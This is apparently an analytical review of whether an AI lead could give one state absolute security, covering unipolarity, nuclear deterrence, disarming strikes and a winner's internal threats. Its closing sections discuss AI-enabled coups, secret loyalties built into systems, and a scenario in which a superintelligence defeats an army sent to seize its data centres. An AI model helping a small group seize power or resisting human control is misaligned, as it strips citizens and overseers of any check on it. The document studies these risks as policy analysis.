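After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States had no military equal, and many scholars expected other major states to combine against it. In 1999 William Wohlforth, who later co-led the eight-system study, argued that this "unipolar" world would be both peaceful and durable. The United States led in economic, military and technological power at once, so no major state had much hope of overtaking it soon. It was also an ocean away from the other major states, which had more reason to worry about their neighbours. A state that tried to match it would alarm those neighbours long before it succeeded. Even an alliance would lack a single army and government.

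For at least two decades events largely bore him out. In *World Out of Balance* (2011), a set of journal articles on a book by Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks, the political scientist Erik Voeten accepted that there was little evidence of powerful states trying to overturn American dominance. According to a 2020 review of *Restraining Great Powers*, T. V. Paul argued that American strength, international institutions and norms against conquest had led states to obstruct American foreign policy, which he called "soft balancing", instead of forming military alliances. Critics reply that soft balancing is just ordinary diplomatic friction. Either way, it did not endanger the United States.

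Analysts disagree about whether the unipolar period continues. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States was still safely above China and far above everyone else. A reply published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that the United States was still the most powerful country but called unipolarity "an artifact of the past".

In a 2011 article and the book *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro accepted that unipolarity could last but argued that it was not peaceful. By his count, the United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War, a far larger share than in the rest of its history.

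Monteiro's explanation starts with a weak state on bad terms with the dominant one. During the Cold War, such a state could often get protection from the other superpower. In a unipolar world, no one can protect it or hold the dominant state to its promises, so it has a strong reason to arm itself, preferably with nuclear weapons. The dominant state sees a growing threat and may attack before the weapons are ready. Other weak states see this and conclude that they should get nuclear weapons too, and sooner. This security dilemma arises between very unequal states and does not depend on parity.

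Events since 2001 give this argument some support. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, a year after President George W. Bush had named it with Iraq and Iran as part of an "axis of evil", and tested its first bomb in 2006. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. But North Korea's nuclear programme began well before 1991, so American dominance cannot be the whole explanation.

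North Korea's weapons have nevertheless worked. Winter-Levy estimated that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet they have little ability to make it do anything it strongly opposes. Wohlforth was mainly concerned with war between major powers and Monteiro with wars against weak states, so both can be right. The difference matters for absolute security because one small country with a few nuclear weapons is enough to prevent it.

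### The response to the attacks of 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, then at the height of its dominance. The government's response came closer to a quest for absolute security than anything else it did in this period. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Applying that rule to every threat with a 1% chance of being real would mean acting on about 99 false alarms for each real threat.

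The 2002 National Security Strategy said that the United States would act against emerging threats before they were fully formed. In international relations terms, this was a doctrine of preventive war, and no great power could stop it. American forces and their Afghan allies had driven the Taliban from power within about two months in 2001. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks, but they found none of the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons that had been the main justification for the invasion.

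Keeping control proved much harder. Insurgents fought the occupation of Iraq for years, and one of their groups grew into the Islamic State, which seized Mosul in 2014. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. About 7,000 American service members died in the two wars and related operations, more than twice the number of people killed on 11 September. Several hundred thousand Afghans, Iraqis and others also died. Winter-Levy cites Vietnam and Afghanistan as wars that the United States lost despite overwhelming technological superiority.

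The American response to the September 11 attacks was not entirely self-defeating. In the two decades that followed, no foreign group carried out an attack on American soil that was nearly as deadly. Better intelligence, stronger cockpit doors and the pursuit of al-Qaeda's leaders probably helped, and none of them required occupying Iraq. The invasion of Iraq is the part of the response least likely to have made Americans safer. It removed a government that did not have the weapons it was accused of having and created room for a terrorist group that had not existed before.

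Parity cannot explain this failure, since nobody involved came close to matching the United States. The Taliban could not threaten to conquer American territory, but they only had to keep fighting until the United States decided that staying was no longer worthwhile. This kind of weakness limits a state's control more than it threatens its survival, and it matters only if the state's idea of security requires it to govern or reshape other societies.

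### How much the cases can prove

Parity explains defeat from outside well. Napoleon and Wilhelmine Germany lost to coalitions that could match them. Neither Qin after unification nor the United States after 1991 lost its position to a rival great power's armies, and Rome kept its position for centuries. The harm they suffered came from rebels, ambitious generals, mistreated allies and armed groups much weaker than themselves. Ending parity would not by itself remove any of these threats.

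It is harder to show that the search for absolute security caused the harm. Rome, Qin and the United States after 1991 all suffered serious losses without a peer rival. Even if only 37% of dominant states suffered such losses, all three cases would show them about one time in twenty. The evidence therefore suggests that such harm is not rare, but doesn't establish that it is inevitable. It also lacks a comparison group. Many states that never dominated anyone have had civil wars and collapsed, and without knowing how often, nobody can tell how much of the danger came from dominance.

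Some dominant states did succeed, and the safest on record tolerated some remaining risk. The Han dynasty held the same dominant position as Qin and kept it for much longer. The United States has had no equal in the Americas since the nineteenth century, and its home territory has been among the safest in the world for most of that time. It achieved this without disarming every neighbour. Canada and Mexico have their own armed forces, and the United States has lived with a hostile government in Cuba since 1959, though it came close to nuclear war over the Soviet missiles there in 1962.

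Advocates of an AI lead can fairly object that none of these states had the kind of advantage they expect from AI. Rome's emperors could not monitor their generals, Qin could not feed the people it conscripted, and the United States could not find every insurgent in Iraq. AI might make some of these tasks much easier, including preventing revolt. History cannot settle whether it would, because no state has been both far ahead of every rival and able to watch everyone under its control.

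## Could AI give one state an advantage its rivals cannot offset?

To end parity, an AI lead would have to grow large, last long enough for the leader to use it, and cancel the nuclear deterrents of the leader's rivals. A state could gain a large and lasting lead without cancelling those deterrents. The United States has an economy about fifteen times as large as Russia's, by Sam Winter-Levy's estimate on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and it still has to avoid pushing Russia into a nuclear war.

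### How a small lead could grow

Better AI systems add to the effort going into AI research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort. If effort grows faster than difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. This is the intelligence explosion that Bostrom described, and in it the leader pulls away from a rival on the same path. If difficulty grows faster, each doubling takes longer and the rival closes the gap.

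In a hypothetical example, a leader starts six months before its rival, and each takes six months to double its capability for the first time. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's.

| Months since the leader began | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Each takes the same time | Each takes 25% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
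| 18 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

In the accelerating case, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.8, then 3.84 and so on, adding up to 30 months. By this arithmetic, the leader would become infinitely capable in month 30, which is impossible. A shortage of chips, slow experiments or a limit on software efficiency would stop the acceleration before then, and the lead would start to shrink.

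Nobody knows which column is closest to reality. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony. Such a lead would require a breakthrough that the leader could defend, and the article reports that even many bullish researchers increasingly doubt that AI will suddenly begin to improve itself much faster than people can improve it. This is evidence of what researchers think, and opinion has often lagged behind progress in AI.

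Pruet, Makanju and other OpenAI employees (2026), in *AI and International Security*, leave open whether AI could give one state an advantage its rivals cannot offset. They compare a world in which AI improves gradually as developers spend more on it with one in which it improves in jumps, and explain how even gradual improvement could have sudden effects. In war, a move may look attractive but turn out badly several steps later. A planner that looks one step too few ahead will make a mistake that a slightly better planner would avoid. A modest difference in ability could therefore matter little for years and then matter a great deal.

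### What keeps rivals close

The gap between the best American and Chinese models seems to be short. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, puts it at two to three months, down from more than a year, despite American limits on chip exports. Its author gives no source, so the figure is only a rough guide. If capability doubled every six months, this gap would make the leader 26% to 41% more capable. If capability doubled every month, the same gap would make it four to eight times as capable.

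Rivals stay close partly because they can copy each other's AI models. They can steal a model's weights, as Aschenbrenner feared, or train their own model on a better model's public answers. They can also build on models whose developers publish the weights. The Cipher Brief piece reports more than 700 million downloads of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, and over 180,000 models derived from them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

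AI might make secrets harder to keep. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about people, such as what a cabinet decided, from secrets about the physical world, which anyone clever enough can discover without spying. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before outside researchers rediscovered and published it. A leading state whose advantage rests on a scientific discovery could lose that advantage if a rival's AI rediscovered it. But the leading state could also make its discovery inside a data centre, where rivals would see no sign of it.

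A state's lead in AI depends on how many copies of its models it can run as well as how good they are. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips and China had 15%. With equally good models, the United States could have run about five times as many copies as China. Kyle Chan wrote in testimony to a House committee that America would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI".

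Five times the computing power would probably not produce discoveries five times as fast, since researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same experiments. Pruet and colleagues list the relationship between computing power and the pace of discovery among the main things nobody can yet measure. They suggest tracking how much useful AI output a country can sustain and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country with fewer chips than its rival might narrow the gap if it could put all its chips to military use within a week.

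China also has advantages that a better AI model would not quickly remove. According to the Cipher Brief piece, China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. These advantages will matter more if the contest depends on factories.

### From better AI to more power

A state with better AI still has to turn it into wealth or weapons. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, examines this step, assuming that AGI exists or is close and considering how it would affect competition between the United States and China. It concludes that building AGI first would not automatically bring dominance, because the AI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes that might be unworkable.

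CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

1. faster economic growth and more productive capacity
2. influence over the information that people around the world receive
3. new military capabilities
4. misaligned AI systems or loss of control on a large scale
5. the political effects that follow from all of these

The leader could lose its advantage through the fourth, or through the fifth if AI put many people out of work and turned them against their government. CNAS also considers four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. An overwhelming advantage would be most likely in the third phase, but the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight.

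Military organisations also take time to change, which limits how quickly they could use what AI offers. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An AI system might design an excellent drone swarm, but a state would still need factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions about how its forces would use the drones. Fearon therefore thinks the state that benefits most may be the one that best reorganises its defence industry, and that this depends more on its politics than on its AI.

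These delays might shrink. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on detecting objects under water ten times faster, so that by 2040 it has advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In this scenario, before the last one first went on patrol, the science would already be fifty years past what the designers expected by the end of the submarines' service. The scenario is illustrative and the tenfold figure is an assumption, but it shows why a military that plans decades ahead could be caught unprepared.

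Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, forecasts in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, even without better robots. He bases this partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending and administration another 21% or 22%, and both are mostly desk work.

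On their own, those figures support a smaller saving. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by about 50% to 70%, making the hardware two to three times cheaper. To make it ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the cost of materials, parts, assembly and launches by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale argues that design and testing also make up most of the price of parts. The instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. He is probably right about specialised parts made in small numbers, but the costs of metal, fuel and test flights will be harder to reduce by automating intellectual work.

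### Why a deterrent survives a lopsided balance

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear missile can destroy a city without that step, so a state that is losing badly on the battlefield can still do terrible damage. Fearon compares the old kind of war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid a much stronger one.

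Fearon thinks this would still hold in a world with AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence. To escape it, a state would need either a strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani add a third possibility, stopping the rival from ordering retaliation.

Pimpale accepts that an attacker would face all these obstacles at once, and that its leaders would also have to overcome their horror of using nuclear weapons. But he thinks the military obstacles remain because removing them is too expensive, and that a large enough AI lead would remove them one by one. Fearon thinks the main obstacles are complexity and missing information, which money can't always overcome. This is the main disagreement about each of the three routes.

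### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. Those who think AI could find them argue that it could combine many weak signals from satellites, underwater drones and other sensors that people could not put together. Pimpale thinks satellites could occasionally reveal a submarine's position, and that AI would make underwater drones good enough to keep following it.

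Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones and sensors would make the oceans transparent enough to expose submarines. The drones would have to be quiet, stay at sea for long periods and communicate under water, which requires better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. But he warns that the risk to submarines would grow if AI and these other technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

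The submarines' owner would also respond, perhaps by using decoys and jamming or by keeping its submarines near home, where its own forces could protect them. Winter-Levy cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for the next twenty years and beyond. However, one side has held a temporary advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. American leaders still did not attempt a disarming strike, and tracking many of the submarines would not have been enough for one.

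Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that can move around and hide. These trucks are easier to find than submarines, and Pimpale notes that they are easy to destroy once found. But Horowitz points out that a truck may move before a weapon arrives, so knowing its position at one moment is not enough. The attacker would have to track every launcher continuously across a very large country. Fearon adds that the defender can move the trucks at random, and no intelligence can predict random movements without information it cannot get.

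A breakthrough that let a rival track submarines reliably would expose some nuclear powers more than others. Britain could lose its deterrent, because it keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. The United States would still have bombers and missiles in underground silos. Russia and China would still have those, plus missiles carried on trucks.

Fearon cites Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, because the calculation grows too quickly as the rival adds decoys. This argument makes a disarming strike look difficult even for a superintelligence, but it does not rule one out. Results of this kind usually show that a problem has no fast exact solution in the worst case, and an attacker could make do with a good approximate solution to the case it faced.

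### Missile defence

Missile defence has always had a cost problem. In Pimpale's illustration, a rival can build another missile for $1 million, while the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the rival can always afford to build more. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's costs stayed the same, the defender would have the advantage.

This assumes that each missile needs one interceptor, but space-based defences may need many more. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. So many are needed because the interceptors orbit the Earth, and only a few are close enough to any one launch site at the right moment. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million, or 160 times as much as Pimpale's missile. The same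 interceptors could deal with missiles launched from other places or at other times, so the true ratio depends on how the rival attacks. A rival could maximise it by launching many missiles at once from a small area.

Rivals can also prepare while a state builds its shield, because they can see interceptors going into orbit. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, would take three years to build, which the essay calls generous. Rivals can also use weapons that a missile shield does not stop. Fearon thinks American missile defence and the 2002 American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans. A state would also have to defend against aircraft, ships and smuggled weapons.

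A missile shield does not have to stop a full attack if a first strike has already destroyed most of the rival's missiles, so the two could succeed together where neither would alone.

### Disabling command systems

A rival cannot retaliate if its leaders cannot give the order or its forces do not receive it. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack early-warning systems outright, though it might confuse or delay them or make officers trust them less. Fearon argues that a country worried about such interference would separate its nuclear systems more strictly from other networks. He also notes that any loss of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

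Governments have prepared for the loss of their commanders since the Cold War. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the general staff, it would have given local commanders the authority to launch. Historians disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviet military ever fully deployed it. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An attacker that cut off a rival's leaders could therefore cause the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

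Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to be more willing to automate parts of their nuclear forces. Automation would make a strike on the leadership less useful and an accidental launch more likely.

### How complete a disarming strike would have to be

Suppose a rival has 200 launchers and an attacker must destroy all of them. If the attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, and success against one makes no difference to the others, the chance of destroying all 200 is

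*p*^200

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 10 |
| 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.95% | 90% | 0.1 |

Success rates this high are very hard to achieve because the attacker must find each launcher, tell it apart from decoys, send its position to a weapon, get the weapon there in time and hit it. If these five steps are independent, an overall rate of 99.95% requires 99.99% at every step.

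An attacker could fire more than one weapon at each launcher. If each weapon succeeds 90% of the time, two would have a 99% chance of destroying the launcher and three would have a 99.9% chance, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If the launcher isn't where the attacker thinks it is, all three will miss. Firing more weapons at each target also uses up the attacker's arsenal faster. A rival that built five convincing decoys for each of its 200 launchers would present 1,200 targets, about twice the essay's figure of roughly 600 Chinese nuclear warheads.

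If each launcher still had a 99% chance of being destroyed but all the failures had a single cause, the attack would destroy all 200 launchers 99% of the time, instead of the 13% for independent failures, and none of them the other 1%. Correlated failures can therefore make a complete strike more likely. They also make the outcome much harder to judge, because an attacker that has seen only the average success rate cannot tell whether its chance of complete success is 13% or 99%.

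A single failure that ruins the whole attack can add to the risk of missing individual launchers. If the attacker has a 99.95% chance of destroying each launcher, a separate 5% chance that the whole plan fails lowers its chance of destroying them all from 90% to 86%. The plan might fail because the targeting software has a flaw or because the rival has learned of the attack. The rival also has a strong reason to cause such a failure, for example by fooling the sensors on which the whole plan relies.

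Testing could not settle these doubts. To be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99.95%, the attacker would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a single failure. Those trials would have to be attacks on the rival's real forces, which the attacker can attempt only once. Fearon contrasts this with air traffic control, which runs every day and lets its operators learn from mistakes. AI could run better simulations, but they would contain any mistakes made by the people or systems that built them. Lalwani asks on the podcast whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty.

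A president might trust AI too readily. Horowitz says people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about as much as it deserves. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down friendly aircraft after the system misidentified the aircraft and its operators relied on it. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest in the first stage, when AI might lead a government to believe it has a surveillance advantage it lacks. He adds that there is still too little evidence to show how AI will affect nuclear stability.

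A strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal would still leave China with about 30 of its 600 warheads, and Russia with about 85 of the roughly 1,700 it had on long-range missiles and at bomber bases in 2025. The surviving warheads would probably be clustered, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy. The number of targets may also grow. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

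Missile defence would then have to stop the surviving warheads. If interceptors had a 90% chance of stopping each of 30 warheads, independently, about three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be 4%. At 99% each, the chance of stopping them all would be 74% against 30 warheads and 43% against 85. Even if both the strike and the defence were extraordinarily good, there would be a substantial risk of losing a city.

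That risk has to be set against the definition of absolute security. A plan with a 90% chance of complete success carries a 10% chance that some launchers survive. If any survivors would retaliate, the attacker takes about as much risk in one day as it would over a century at 0.1% a year. A government might accept this if it believed a war was coming anyway, but few would call it safety. The attacker's values matter too. According to the essay on the second strike, a state that cared little for its citizens would need a smaller lead before it was willing to attack. A reader replied that AI systems might need a smaller lead still, since they can survive as copies and rebuild after losing almost everything else.

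### Whether rivals could keep up

Pimpale thinks a rival that noticed the danger could build more weapons, try to disrupt the leader's AI programme or negotiate a treaty, but he is pessimistic about all three. If the leader's costs have fallen and the rival's have not, each new silo may cost more than the weapons needed to destroy it. Disruption works only early on, and a leader that expects to win has little reason to sign a treaty. His forecast for the mid-2030s therefore depends on the leader keeping a large lead in AI for long enough to build vast numbers of satellites, interceptors and drones. A lead of two to three months would be far too short if the rival could soon match the leader's cost savings.

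The essay on the second strike reaches a more mixed conclusion. It argues that a nuclear deterrent mainly buys time, which helps only a state that can use the time to develop its own AI. Because China has its own AI industry, the essay concludes that the United States would probably fail to overcome China's deterrent even after winning the race to AGI. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its position would gradually weaken unless another country, such as China, supplied it with chips and models. Smaller nuclear powers would be the most vulnerable.

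A single nuclear-armed rival is enough to prevent absolute security, so the leading state in AI would need a large lead over the strongest such rival. At present, that rival is also the closest behind in AI.

A leader might try to get around nuclear deterrents instead of destroying them. The same essay describes a state that uses its wealth and conventional strength to demand one concession at a time, none important enough to justify a nuclear war. The state might also covertly attack its rival's industry, or use AI-written propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless. The essay cites the Soviet Union, which collapsed after decades of a costly arms race without losing a war to the United States. The author admits that nobody can be sure which demand would provoke a nuclear war, since leaders respond partly out of fear for their own survival and sometimes out of personal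 pride.

Extremely persuasive AI might remove that uncertainty by predicting or controlling what the rival's leaders would do. Fearon thinks such mind control could defeat nuclear deterrence, though he adds that nuclear weapons might then be among the smaller problems. He also warns against crediting AI with any power that physics allows, because then no defence would matter and the discussion would have no limits. The essay suggests that the rival's leaders would have AI advisers too, with the advantage of arguing for the truth. This would protect China's leaders better than those of a country that had to rent its AI from the state trying to manipulate it.

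## Would the winner itself be secure?

If a state disarmed every nuclear rival, no foreign army could threaten it. Its leaders could still be threatened by their own generals, officials, engineers and citizens, by the defeated peoples they ruled, and by the AI systems they had used to win and still depended on.

Dictators have usually had more to fear from people close to them than from foreign enemies. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders overthrew 205 of them in coups, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. A world without foreign enemies would probably have saved somewhat more than one in twenty, because foreign governments also encouraged some of the coups. Most of these dictators would probably still have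 fallen, as the Qin dynasty did without any foreign rival of its own size.

### Anarchy and hierarchy

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney gives a general reason why removing every rival might not make people safe. He calls his account republican security theory, after a long tradition of thought about republics in which several powers check one another.

Deudney starts from the idea that people are safe when something restrains those who could do violence to them. The restraint may be physical, such as a mountain range or a lack of powerful weapons. Where physical restraints are missing, people have to create political ones, as Inoguchi (2008) explains in a review of *Bounding Power*.

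Deudney thinks two arrangements fail to provide security. One is anarchy among groups that can easily destroy one another, which he calls "first anarchy". Better weapons have widened the area over which groups can do this, and nuclear missiles have extended it to the whole planet. The other is hierarchy, in which one authority rules everyone else. A government strong enough to stop its subjects from killing one another is also strong enough to kill them, and Deudney considers this threat potentially as severe as first anarchy.

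A government can be a severe threat to its own people, as it was in Cambodia. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge government caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million people, about a fifth of the population, through execution, starvation and overwork. The killing ended because Vietnam invaded and overthrew the government after the Khmer Rouge attacked Vietnamese villages. Under a singleton, no neighbour could overthrow such a government.

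The argument against seeking a singleton through AI is that it would give one authority power that nobody could resist. This would end first anarchy, which would be a real gain, but anything that made a revolt or a rival's return less likely would also make a bad government harder to stop. Better AI would therefore increase both the protection and the danger. Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied republican security theory to superintelligence in a 2024 article in *Isonomia Quarterly*. Rendall and colleagues cite it among the works arguing that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world.

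Deudney's alternative is "negarchy", an order in which several bodies restrain one another. His main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states kept their own militias, so the federal government had no monopoly on legitimate force, but they were too closely bound together to be independent countries. Deudney thinks the whole world now needs a government built on mutual restraint.

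An obvious weakness of the example is that the arrangement ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Bodies that can restrain one another can usually also fight one another. Another problem, which Inoguchi raises, is that Deudney doesn't explain how the world could reach such a government without the violence and rigid hierarchy he wants to avoid. The winner of an AI race might create one from above, but it would have to give other countries real power over itself at a time when nobody could force it to.

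A singleton could be a democratic world government, so Deudney's argument applies only to a singleton that nobody can restrain. The winner would have to decide how much restraint it could accept and still consider itself secure.

### Whose security

After a victory, some of the winning nation's people could be very safe while others were in great danger, even though the term "national security" suggests that a whole nation is safe or unsafe together.

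Kissinger's maxim applies within a state as well as between states, because a ruler whom nobody can seriously harm cannot be stopped from harming his citizens.

The conflict is milder if losing office is not a serious harm. A defeated president in a stable democracy usually goes home with a pension, so citizens can remove a leader without threatening the leader's life. Many dictators expect prison or death if they lose power, which gives them a much stronger motive to make themselves impossible to remove.

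The conquered would have the least protection, and democracy in the winning country would do little for them if they could not vote there. Britain extended the vote to most of its own adults in 1918 but went on governing India without giving most Indians a say. In 1943 a famine in Bengal killed at least two million people, and the wartime government in London was slow to send food. The economist Amartya Sen observed that large famines in India stopped after independence, when governments had to face elections and a free press.

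Some philosophers would say that even well-treated subjects lack something important. Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has an unchecked capacity to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) assesses a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government against this standard and five others, including accountability and whether people could correct the system or shut it down.

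The arrangement fails four of Rost's six tests. He thinks better institutions might fix two of the failures, by limiting the AI's remit and making the arrangement hold up under stress. The other two are harder to fix. Citizens could not follow the reasons for the AI's decisions, and they could not effectively contest the decisions of an AI that was permanently more capable than they were.

Central banks and constitutional courts also know more than most citizens do, but legislatures can monitor them and take back their powers. Rost argues that such checks begin to fail together when the gap in ability is very large, because they all rely on people understanding what the institution is doing. If three independent checks each catch an abuse 80% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If instead they all fail whenever the overseers cannot understand the system, and that happens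 20% of the time, having three checks is no better than having one.

Rost analyzes an AI that governs, but people would face a similar difficulty under human rulers who relied on systems that no outsider understood. His standard is demanding, and he acknowledges that no existing institution of this kind meets all six requirements perfectly. Someone who mainly wants to survive may care more about how likely a ruler is to do harm than about whether the ruler could. But evidence about that likelihood is hard to get when the ruler can control what people know.

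### What happens when soldiers and officials are machines

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes this check in Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* (2026). Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and officials who doubt that an order is legal can question it or carry it out slowly.

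In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers in the elite units that the plotters needed to storm the Russian parliament were unwilling to attack, and the coup collapsed in three days. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The government replaced and later imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order.

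AI soldiers and officials might never refuse, which is why Aschenbrenner thought a dictator who had them would be safe from revolt. But anyone who gained control of the machines could use them to replace the dictator. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
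- Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the government or the public.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan a coup, hack opponents or design weapons.

Obedient machines would also make plots harder to detect, because plotters would need fewer people. If each person a plotter approaches has a 2% chance of reporting the plot, a plot that needs 100 people has a 13% chance of staying secret, while one that needs three has a 94% chance.

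A ruler who used AI to defeat his enemies could become more vulnerable to the few people who control it, such as the engineers who train his systems, the administrators who can change them and the official who holds the passwords. Rome's emperors were similarly vulnerable to the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected them. In AD 193 the guards murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

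The usurper might come from a company. The political scientist Andy Hall, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), distinguishes a company that becomes too powerful for any government to resist from a government that uses AI to make opposition impossible. He recalls that in 2017 OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman worried that Elon Musk could become a dictator if he controlled the company and it built AGI. A state that relied on a private developer to win the race would have to worry about both.

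The online essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that the winner's political system would make little difference. In its example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds a superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence defeats the army. If Congress orders the agency to hand over control, the agency can refuse. Democracy would survive only as long as whoever controlled the system allowed it to.

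A reader replied that such an outcome was much less certain, citing the American failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The reader also noted that nuclear weapons had not produced the tyranny people expected. The members of a conspiracy have their own interests, so some would probably leak or sabotage the plan, and the data centres would still depend on the surrounding country for electricity and staff.

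These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover would be easy while AI still needs people, but they weaken as robots learn to run power stations and AI agents replace the staff who might have leaked. A group could also use its position quietly for years before openly defying anyone.

Much depends on whom the AI systems obey. If they obey whoever gives the orders, a few insiders can take over. If they refuse illegal orders, they could do what the reluctant officers did in Moscow. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers build AI that refuses to help with coups and check it for secret loyalties. But someone has to decide what the law is, and a ruler who controlled the courts, or the training of new systems, could change which orders the systems treat as illegal.

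*By Strong Default* considers an AI that would protect democracy even from the AI's own owners. If its builders defined that aim badly, it would be hard to correct, like the permanent restrictions that Patell and Guest considered. The AI might also stop people from replacing democracy with something better.

Davidson also warns that the race itself could concentrate power before anyone had won. If AI made events unfold ten times faster, a government that took a day to decide would in effect be as slow as one that takes ten days now, and there would be pressure to let one person decide alone. Davidson prefers to give democratic institutions AI advisers and negotiators that could keep up with events. Once the winner had no rivals left, it would have less need to hurry, but no one outside the country could press its leaders to give back the emergency powers they had gained during the race.

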